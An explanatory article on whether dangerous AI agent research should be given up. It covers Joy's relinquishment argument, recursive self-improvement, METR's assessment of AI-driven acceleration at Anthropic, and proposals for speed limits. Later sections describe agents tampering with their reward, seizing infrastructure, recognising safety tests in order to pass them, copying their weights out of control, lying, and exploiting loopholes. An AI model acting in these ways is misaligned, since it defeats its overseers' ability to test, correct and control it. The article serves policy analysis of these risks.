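# Dangerous research on artificial agents: whether some of it should be given up

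## What is in dispute, and where the idea of relinquishment came from

Relinquishment is a decision not to pursue a line of research because its likely results look too dangerous. The word became established in debates about technology in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy applied it to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. The current dispute is about artificial agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions they choose themselves. Some research on these agents may create dangers that no design of the finished system can contain. People disagree about whether any research does this, and about whether anyone should or could give up research that does.

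### What an artificial agent is

A program that only answers questions stops after answering, and a person decides what to do with the answer. An agent takes a goal, breaks it into steps, carries out a step, checks the result and picks the next one. A question-answering program asked about a trip returns an itinerary, while an agent can also book the flights. Both may run on the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers turning a model into an agent by adding "scaffolding", software that gives the model a memory, a web browser or control of a computer and lets it plan and act repeatedly.

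The field has no standard definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare the wording of two leading companies. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree, along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (keeping memory, context and intent consistent over time). A rule against "agents" would therefore cover different systems depending on who interpreted it.

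*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) is a present-day call to give up fully autonomous agents. It uses a more precise scale, which sorts systems by how much people leave to the model. In a simple tool call, the model picks a function and its inputs. In a multi-step agent, people decide only which functions exist, and the model decides which to use, when, and whether to continue. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

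### Why danger can come before release

Suppose a laboratory wants to train an agent to run month-long projects unsupervised. It first does research to find out how, for instance which training tasks teach a model to keep to a plan for weeks. In development, it applies the method to a particular system by training a large model, refining it and connecting it to tools. Internal use begins when the laboratory's own staff put the agent to work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal use as use "exclusively for the developing organization". Public release gives outsiders access. The stages overlap in practice, since an agent in internal use may help with the research for its successor.

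Companies have focused much of their safety testing on the moment of release, which suits products such as cars and toys, whose main danger is to the customer. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explains in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* why this suits AI less well. Before release, a thief may steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run it. An employee may misuse the model, or an agent may pursue a goal nobody intended while the company is using it or even still training it. METR adds that training is harder to reverse than use, because a company can end the risks of use by switching the model off, but the weights can still be stolen. The same reasoning applies to the earlier stage of developing training methods. Nobody can recall a method once others have learned it, so a laboratory could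 create a danger without ever running a dangerous agent itself.

Developers can use a model internally for weeks or months before release. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic was using an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Neither law forbids a line of research, and Delaney and colleagues note that neither sets a minimum standard for a developer's plan.

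### Four responses to one project

If the laboratory chose relinquishment, it would either never train the month-long agent or wait until it had met conditions set in advance, such as having a reliable test for hidden goals. It would give up a research avenue, meaning a line of work with a common aim or method. The avenue here is training agents to plan over months, so the laboratory could still build agents that work for an hour.

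A moratorium is a stop that its supporters expect to end. The best-known proposal for AI, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, called for six months without training models larger than GPT-4. It would not have banned other AI research or systems already on the market (*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, 2023). The main difference from relinquishment is that work resumes by default when a moratorium with a fixed date expires, whereas relinquished work stays stopped.

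Management by design means that the laboratory trains the agent and builds limits into it. The agent might have to halt every evening for approval, or have no access to the servers that hold its own weights. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) supplies the premise that autonomy is a design decision, and that a developer can make a very capable agent that still stops at intervals to consult its user. But an agent that waits for approval every evening is no longer running unsupervised, and running unsupervised was the point of the project. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the general trade-off, in which an agent gains autonomy only when direction from outside becomes weaker or less frequent. Design also protects only against the system as built, because a rival who learns the training method can leave the limits out.

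Under oversight, someone other than the researchers decides whether the work can proceed. A regulator or review board would read the laboratory's plan, permit or refuse the training run, and inspect the work as it went on. Reviewers might require design changes, or they might refuse the run altogether, which would have the same result as relinquishment.

### Joy's argument

The case for preferring relinquishment to everything else goes back to *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Joy (2000) in the April 2000 issue of the magazine *Wired*. Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and a programmer whose networking software was widely used. He wrote that his unease began in 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil predict in a hotel bar that people would turn into robots or merge with them.

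Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology (building at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics under the letters GNR. He argued that their shared danger is self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a robot that builds robots can make copies that each make more, so a single laboratory accident could do damage without any obvious limit.

He also argued that these technologies would be easier to obtain. Building nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, but GNR would require no rare materials or large facilities, so knowledge alone would enable a small group to cause mass destruction. This premise extends the argument from weapons to research, because controls on materials would not work if knowledge were the only scarce ingredient.

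Joy also did not expect researchers to stop on their own. Companies were pursuing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit, through small steps that each looked sensible. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project physicists kept building the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat had removed their original reason for it.

Joy then considered other ways to avoid the danger. He argued that escaping into space would abandon most of humanity, and that the danger might follow those who left. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed protecting the biosphere with a kind of immune system made of tiny machines, but Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere itself. He thought shields against GNR in general would come too late or be as dangerous as what they were meant to stop. He concluded, "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment".

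He cited the United States as a precedent, since it had abandoned biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. He said it did so because such weapons take enormous effort to create but very little to copy, so a country that invents them ends up arming its enemies. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder for GNR, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate commercial work. He proposed inspecting computer networks as well as buildings, on an unprecedented scale, and having scientists and engineers take an ethical oath. He accepted that this would mean losing some privacy and some trade secrecy.

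Joy's argument works by eliminating alternatives, so it is only as strong as his list of them, which is short. He did not consider banning a few narrow designs while letting the rest of each field continue under supervision. He also never specified which technologies he wanted people to give up, and his critics took him to mean whole fields.

He partly anticipated present worries about AI. He thought intelligent robots possible by 2030 and saw only a small step from there to robots that make evolved copies of themselves. This was an early version of the worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. But he regarded replication inside computer networks as a nuisance that could at worst take down a network. That view now looks too optimistic, since Delaney and colleagues list among the risks of internal use that an AI system might copy its own weights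 out of its developer's control.

### The replies from Kurzweil and More

Kurzweil agreed with much of this, and had often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, published that October, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that they disagreed about how much to give up. Theodore Kaczynski, who had killed three people in a bombing campaign against industrial society, wanted to renounce all technology, which Kurzweil called "neither desirable nor feasible". He called giving up an entire field, such as nanotechnology, untenable.

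He gave several reasons. Miniaturisation was leading many industries towards nanotechnology at once, so no one could halt it by stopping a single project. The research that might produce a deadly germ was also producing treatments for AIDS and cancer. A company or country that stopped would ruin itself economically. A broad ban would drive the work underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise.

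This last point depends on how cheaply people can do the work in secret. Kurzweil had in mind a routine biotechnology laboratory. Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and spending on that scale is hard to hide. But training a smaller model on the outputs of an existing one costs far less.

Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up narrowly defined work inside a field while the rest continues. One of his examples was a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute that nanotechnologists should not build physical things able to replicate in a natural environment. Another was the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which a machine has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server that can withhold them. Kurzweil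 also wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance alongside these narrow bans. For the laboratory with the month-long agent, a comparable rule might permit long projects but forbid any agent that can copy its own weights. Such a rule is partly management by design and partly a ban on building the agent any other way.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. He said these self-replicating programs had done damage worth less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks, but gave no source for the figure. He foresaw the objection that viruses rarely kill anyone, and answered that people would respond far more intensely to a deadlier threat. A record of small losses shows that people can recover from ordinary attacks, but it is weak evidence about an accident that leaves nobody able to respond, which is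 where Joy's argument is strongest.

Two decades later, Kurzweil (2023) took the same position on AI in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, where he declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter. He found its criterion, AI "more powerful than GPT-4", too vague to be practical, and expected those who paused to fall behind those who did not. He wanted a "more tailored way" but did not name the work he would restrict.

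The philosopher Max More had answered Joy sooner and more harshly. He led the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation that favoured using technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and wrote its *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* in May 2000. He credited Kurzweil there with the idea of fine-grained relinquishment, so the idea was circulating before the October essay.

More's practical objection was that Joy's plan needed the agreement of six billion people, many of whom wanted the medical benefits and some of whom wanted the weapons. He added that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because hostile groups would continue the research after careful ones had stopped. He concluded that open societies should speed up their research to have the best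 defences. This argument has force when the threat is a hostile rival, but much less when it is the laboratory accident Joy warned of, where the danger comes from the careful developer's own machine.

More also objected on moral grounds, comparing Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief demands little and offers a chance at an infinite reward. He conceded that relinquishment would be rational if it greatly reduced the risk of extinction and sacrificed little. But he put its chance of success at practically zero, and he said the losses would include everyone who went on dying of diseases that the new technologies might cure. In a press release later that month, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, More (2000) called holding back "complicity in the face of entropy and death".

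More went further, writing that relinquishment might not be the right choice for people who value the free search for knowledge and progress, even if it improved the odds of survival. Evidence about treaties or inspections could not settle that disagreement. He allowed for voluntary fine-grained relinquishment where a safer technical path existed, but he expected less careful developers to ignore it.

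Joy and Kurzweil both assumed that people can decide beforehand which technologies to give up. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted this. In the passages excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he observed that people cannot say even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society on balance. His objection also applies to narrow bans, but less strongly, because a ban on agents that copy themselves, for example, requires a judgement about one specific danger rather than the whole future of a technology.

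The four positions on the laboratory's month-long agent are to give up the work, to make the agent safe by design, to allow the work under supervision, and to leave the laboratory free to proceed. Their supporters disagree about whether anyone can recognise unmanageable research before doing it, whether restraint has held in other sciences and what was lost as a result, and whether anyone could check that a ban on AI research was being kept.

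## Recursive self-improvement, the research most often proposed for a limit

In the second half of 2026, campaigners, a senior United Nations official and the head of a leading AI company all called for limits on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build successors that go on to build their own. Some wanted companies to stop, while the company head wanted a delay of a few months before each new model could work on the next one.

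RSI also makes management by design harder. Suppose a laboratory trains its month-long agent to stop every evening for approval, and the agent then helps to design a successor. The laboratory has to make sure that the successor stops too, and it has to do the same for every later generation, with less time for each if the process speeds up.

### How the loop works

AI research takes a great deal of labour. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* explains that much of it consists of adjusting training settings, running thousands of tests and comparing the outputs of models. A company can have its current model write code and run experiments, so that its researchers finish the next model sooner. The next model is more capable and takes over more of the work, so the one after that arrives sooner still. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* stresses that each round also leaves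 less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps build its successor.

Tom Davidson, who studies this scenario at the non-profit Forethought Research, told Transformer that the effect could be large because a company with an AI system as good as a top AI researcher could run thousands or millions of copies. He thinks fewer than a hundred such researchers drive the biggest innovations in the field. Estimates of the effect vary widely, and all are guesses about systems that nobody had yet built. Research based on interviews with AI researchers suggests that progress could become two to 20 times faster, while Davidson has raised the possibility of a thousand-fold leap in capabilities within a year.

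Recursive self-improvement (RSI) can mean two things. In assisted research, people choose the questions, judge the results and decide what to train, while AI does a growing share of the labour. In full RSI, an AI system designs and trains its successor with no human involvement. Anthropic already does assisted research on a large scale. Its model Claude writes over 90% of its own code, according to Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which takes the figure from the company's share-offering documents. But a person who decides which of fifty ideas deserves an expensive training run still has a lot of control over the result, even if AI writes all the code.

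Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also separates assistance from full RSI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called full RSI "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" and wrote that AI could not yet manage it but might soon be able to.

There is no obvious place to draw a line on recursive self-improvement, because a company can hand its research over to AI one task at a time. A rule against only full recursive self-improvement would forbid nothing that Anthropic says it can do today, but one that covered all AI-assisted research would forbid the daily work of every leading laboratory.

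### A worked example

Suppose that the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and that each later generation takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The second takes 8.4 months, the third 5.9 months and the eighth about one month. As the number of generations grows, the total time approaches 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months but never exceeds it. The first eight generations would take about 37.7 months, leaving 2.3 months for all later ones.

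The 0.7 is invented, so this is an illustration rather than a forecast. But it shows why people worry about noticing too late. For three years the developers would see each model arrive somewhat sooner than the last, and then they would have a few weeks to respond to everything that came after.

No real laboratory could produce endless generations, so something must break the pattern. One candidate is diminishing returns, where researchers find the easy improvements first and have to work harder for later ones. Suppose each new model triples the research a company can do, while the next improvement takes 2.1 times as much work as the last. Each generation then takes 2.1 ÷ 3, or 0.7, times as long as the one before, as in the example. If the next improvement took four times as much work, each generation would take a third longer than the one before, and improvement would keep slowing.

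Limited computing power might also slow the process. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power that AI labour cannot replace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, tripling the labour without adding computing power multiplies research output by only the square root of three, or about 1.7. If the next improvement still needs 2.1 times as much work, the second generation takes about 14.5 months instead of 8.4. The same gain in AI ability then leads to a slowdown instead of a runaway process. A company could buy more computing power, but that takes time and money.

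Slow experiments would have a milder effect. If training and testing a large model always took at least three months, progress in the example would stop accelerating at the fifth generation. New models would then arrive every three months, which is very fast by past standards but would give people a fixed amount of time to examine each one.

Economists ask whether the feedback is strong enough to keep the acceleration going without extra help. In the example, this means asking whether each generation continues to take less time to develop than the one before. In July 2026 METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham about a paper that models this question. Seeing research speed up once does not answer it, because a company that adopts good AI tools will get faster even if the gains then level off.

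### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence on a real laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

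METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch that combines results from many standard tests into one score. METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The estimate does not mean that the models became 1.9 times as capable.

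The estimate depends on models that the public has never seen, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend. The internal models rule out that reading. So an outsider who can test only released models might miss an acceleration of this size.

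The estimate also depends on how METR did the analysis. METR reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. A result of 1.1 would leave almost no speed-up to explain. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to tests than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

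METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this very uncertain. The 80% is a share of the extra speed, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the company is moving at twice its old pace, then on the simplest reading it would still move at about 1.2 times that pace without AI. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

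Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR found such answers hard to interpret.

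Anthropic had not reached full recursive self-improvement. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. The speed-up came mainly from people working with AI assistance, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It also found no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop further progress over the next twelve months. This last finding bears most directly on whether self-improvement can sustain itself, but METR is not confident in it because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

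METR lists ways it could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a doubling less impressive, and the index concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers. In the other direction, some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and the index has sometimes understated how much models changed in practical use.

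Readers cannot settle these doubts for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra points out that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the continuing acceleration mainly to AI. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than it would like.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster. The second concern is reasonable, and withholding details because of it is a small act of relinquishment, which limits publication of the research but not the research itself. But the redactions also let the company with the most to lose from a limit on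 RSI control much of the evidence about whether one is needed.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has a written definition of the point at which AI-driven research becomes a serious concern. It is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can reach its threshold for automated research in either of two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says is not close. The other is dramatic acceleration, and it has two parts:

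- Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve at twice the baseline rate, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. The baseline takes account of the fastest extended progress the company saw without significant help from AI.
- Automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.

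The policy adds that the trend must look likely to produce still more acceleration if it continues.

Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling the productivity of researchers. A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into training and how efficiently the software uses it. If AI speeds up only the software, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. For example, if software and computing power had each contributed half of past progress, software would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it. Because labour is only half of what software research needs in her model, she squares the range and gets a four- to nine-fold increase in research labour. After allowing for the easy ideas that researchers have already used up, her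 estimate is roughly ten-fold.

That is near the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, a match Cotra regards as surprisingly good. The match is only modest support, since the model is very simple and the staff's answers are informal. Her calculation also gives a reason for caution, because ideas get harder to find, so AI has to keep adding more labour just to hold progress at the new pace and would have to add even more to speed it up further.

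Cotra nevertheless concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR measured a faster pace but did not establish that it would compound.

In a report published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. It was less definite in the private version, where it admitted that exceeding a factor of two seemed "plausible", as quoted by Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July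 was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

On 2 November, in documents for its share offering, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the documents to say that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the same documents, Anthropic admitted that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

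There is good reason to let expectations count, because test scores for a finished model reflect research that is already over, and a company that waited for them would always act late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

Reaching the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. The policy calls for the company to monitor its AI development more closely, strengthen security and do more testing of its models' goals. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

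### What the calls for a limit ask for

Amodei first publicly called for a slowdown on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons included the faster progress since the summer and an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He wrote that RSI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", but he did not ask anyone to stop it. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with China. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he also favoured checkpoints, where a model that reached a set level of capability could advance only with evidence that it had particular safety properties.

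The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, wanted more. On 28 September its policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to a joint statement on AI by several heads of state. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) asked governments to press companies to limit the use of RSI immediately, until researchers know how to make it safe. He credited this demand to Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. He also asked governments to invest in hardware that could help verify a future agreement between China and the United States.

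Brakel's demand is for a moratorium that would be lifted once the safety research was complete. He did not say which uses of AI in research count as RSI, how far companies should limit them, or who would decide that the safety research was complete. If the demand covers assisted research, it would immediately change the work of thousands of people, but if it covers only full RSI, companies could comply for now without changing anything.

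The institute went further in a statement on 18 November, in which its president, Anthony Aguirre, said that Anthropic should "immediately stop the drive for RSI" and push for binding laws that require its competitors to stop too. He named no date or condition for starting again, so this is closer to relinquishment than the September demand was. A separate, broader open letter that the institute promoted calls for curbs on Anthropic's political influence and rejects its "reckless bid for technological dominance", so it is more a complaint about Anthropic than a rule for research. Its signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI.

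Aguirre's demand for binding laws answers the objection that a company that stops alone leaves the work to its rivals. In 2000, More made the same objection to Joy. It is stronger in 2026, when several companies are close in ability. But a law in one country does not bind laboratories in another.

### The companies' answers

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, made a more specific proposal. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists five principles for a law covering the most advanced developers, including a speed limit on self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days, no one could use a model much more capable than its predecessors to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei compared the measure to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

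Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

In the worked example, eight generations took about 38 months. A 14-day wait between generations brings the total to about 41 months, and a 90-day wait brings it to about 58. Any fixed wait also removes the 40-month limit, since new generations can never arrive closer together than the wait. That is an advantage over a general promise to go slower. However, the example exaggerates the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while the new one waited.

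The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that the offer is far too small, as he explains in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had understood Amodei to be proposing to slow to 50, when the driver needed to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the 50 to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that a takeoff would run through six more generations of Claude, in which case six such waits would total only twelve weeks. His criticism is strongest if nobody yet knows how to make a self-improving system safe, since a short delay is useful only if people can find and fix the problem in that time. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei asserts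 that careful choices can make the risks very small but does not argue for it.

Others objected to any legal limit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called the essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that Amodei, who writes at length about aligning AI, says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. He also expects that rich laboratories would shape the rules written for them and keep newcomers out. His objections apply to any limit that depends on a regulator, including the ban Aguirre wants.

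OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI and Google have still continued the research. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

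A company would hesitate to wait alone mainly because its competitors are close behind. Amodei himself estimates that the leading American laboratories are seldom more than a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. If American companies waited 90 days at each generation and Chinese companies did not wait, the lead could disappear within two to four generations.

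## The case for giving up some research

Supporters of relinquishment think that for some agents no wait between models, of 90 days or longer, would be enough, because nobody yet has a method of finding out whether those agents are safe. Their argument has four premises:

1. The harm could be irreversible.
2. Present design methods cannot rule it out.
3. The research can cause the harm, even if nobody releases a product.
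4. A stop buys useful time even if some people do not join it.

If the harm were reversible, people could let the research go ahead and repair any damage. If design methods were good enough, they could rely on those. If only finished products were dangerous, they could regulate the products. The fourth premise matters because it is unlikely that everybody would stop.

### Harm that nobody could repair

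Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they say that cyberattacks, mass unemployment and AI-assisted surveillance could all be catastrophic, but that people would probably survive and could respond. If an AI system permanently took power away from people, nobody could correct the mistake. They think this would plausibly end in extinction, because the system might kill everyone to stop them building rivals, or as a side effect of pursuing its other goals.

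They report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. These are opinions about an event that has never happened, so a sceptic can reasonably give them little weight. A sceptic can also reply, as More did to Joy, that delay does irreversible harm too, because people die waiting for a cure.

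Scher and colleagues answer that governments already demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people, for example in the nuclear industry. That is a good reason to take a 10% risk seriously, but it does not show that a research ban is the right precaution. A ban that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would do much less good than one that cut it to 1%, and its drawbacks might be just as great.

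### Why present methods give no guarantee

Automated training shapes a model's behaviour by setting billions or trillions of weights, and nobody can give the model a goal by editing them. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have yet to solve much easier problems. Users can still trick leading models into producing forbidden material, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts.

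In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a more specific worry about reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding results. He considers an agent that is at least as good as people at forming theories about the world and gathers information whenever that is worthwhile. The agent also treats tampering with its own reward signal as a possible way to score highly, and can try this without losing much. Cohen thinks such an agent would probably take over human infrastructure if it were able to. It could then set its reward to the maximum and use ever more energy to prevent anyone from interrupting it, with human extinction as a likely side effect.

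According to LawZero's short biography *Michael Cohen*, this result depends on several assumptions, and most of Cohen's research looks for designs that violate them, "with some success". One design keeps the agent in a sealed room and divides its life into episodes. The agent cares only about reward in the current episode, which ends before anyone can open the door, so it gains nothing by influencing the world outside. Cohen thinks people could build this, but it would be inconvenient for businesses that want an agent to deal constantly with the outside world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists other remedies, such as giving an agent narrow knowledge, restricting its actions or letting it plan only a short way ahead.

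The second premise is therefore false if it refers to all agents. It is more plausible for agents, such as the month-long one, whose purpose requires the features a cautious designer would remove.

### Why testing may not settle the question

Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued in *Science* in 2024 that laboratories cannot rely on building the most capable planners first and testing them afterwards. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent would escape human control if it could. Giving the agent a real opportunity would cause a disaster if the agent took it. The tester could instead fake the opportunity, perhaps with a simulation that looks like the real world. But a capable agent may recognise the simulation and behave well because it realises that its developers will release it only if it does. The test would then not show what the agent would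 do with a real opportunity. *Position* (2025) repeats the argument and notes that people also behave differently in job interviews.

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, quotes the paper's conclusion that "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs", or long-term planning agents. In the interview, Cohen confirmed that the paper defines an LTPA as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long period. His main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to pursue distant rewards. The month-long agent would qualify if the laboratory trained it by rewarding completed projects.

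The argument does not cover models that only imitate people. Cohen thinks such a model would be about as capable as the people it copied, however much computing it did internally. He conceded that someone might retrain it for another goal and unlock greater abilities. He described the chatbots of 2024 as a hybrid, since their strength came from imitating human text and the reinforcement learning added afterwards was weak. A model becomes more like the agents his argument covers as more of its ability comes from reinforcement learning. The argument also excludes weak agents, because a tester can give them a real opportunity to misbehave and survive the result.

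The interviewer asked whether testers could trick the agent. Cohen replied that this would work until one agent saw through the trick. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that their method worked on the best agents available, and none of those results would apply to the first agent that could recognise a test.

Even if this is right, some tests can still be informative. Suppose that 20% of agents of some kind are dangerous, meaning that they would escape if they could, and that a dangerous agent recognises a fake test half the time and otherwise gives itself away. An agent that passes then has an 11% chance of being dangerous, down from 20%. If dangerous agents recognise 90% of tests, the chance after a pass is 18%, and if they recognise all of them, it stays at 20%. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows the recognition rate for an agent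 that hides it. Repeating the test helps only if an agent that recognises one version might miss another. A failed test is much more informative than a passed one, because an agent that tries to escape from a simulation gives its developers a clear reason to stop.

The dilemma also applies only to tests of behaviour. If researchers could read an agent's goals from its weights, they would not have to give it a chance to escape. Scher and colleagues regard the inner workings of today's models as "effectively opaque", so this is not yet an alternative.

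A good record can mislead even when an agent has no hidden intentions. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared AI training with the evolution of human appetites. Someone watching early humans would have seen them eating roughly what they needed to stay healthy. Their sweet tooth became obvious only once they were clever enough to make new foods. An agent could likewise pass every test honestly and still do something harmful when it had more options.

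Cohen accepts that some long-term planners would be harmless or even "magnificent", but objects that nobody knows how to identify or build them. The testing argument is therefore about the burden of proof, so developers should not build the agent until a valid test exists. The argument includes no estimate of the probability of disaster, and someone who thinks disaster is extremely unlikely could accept everything Cohen says about tests and still reject the ban.

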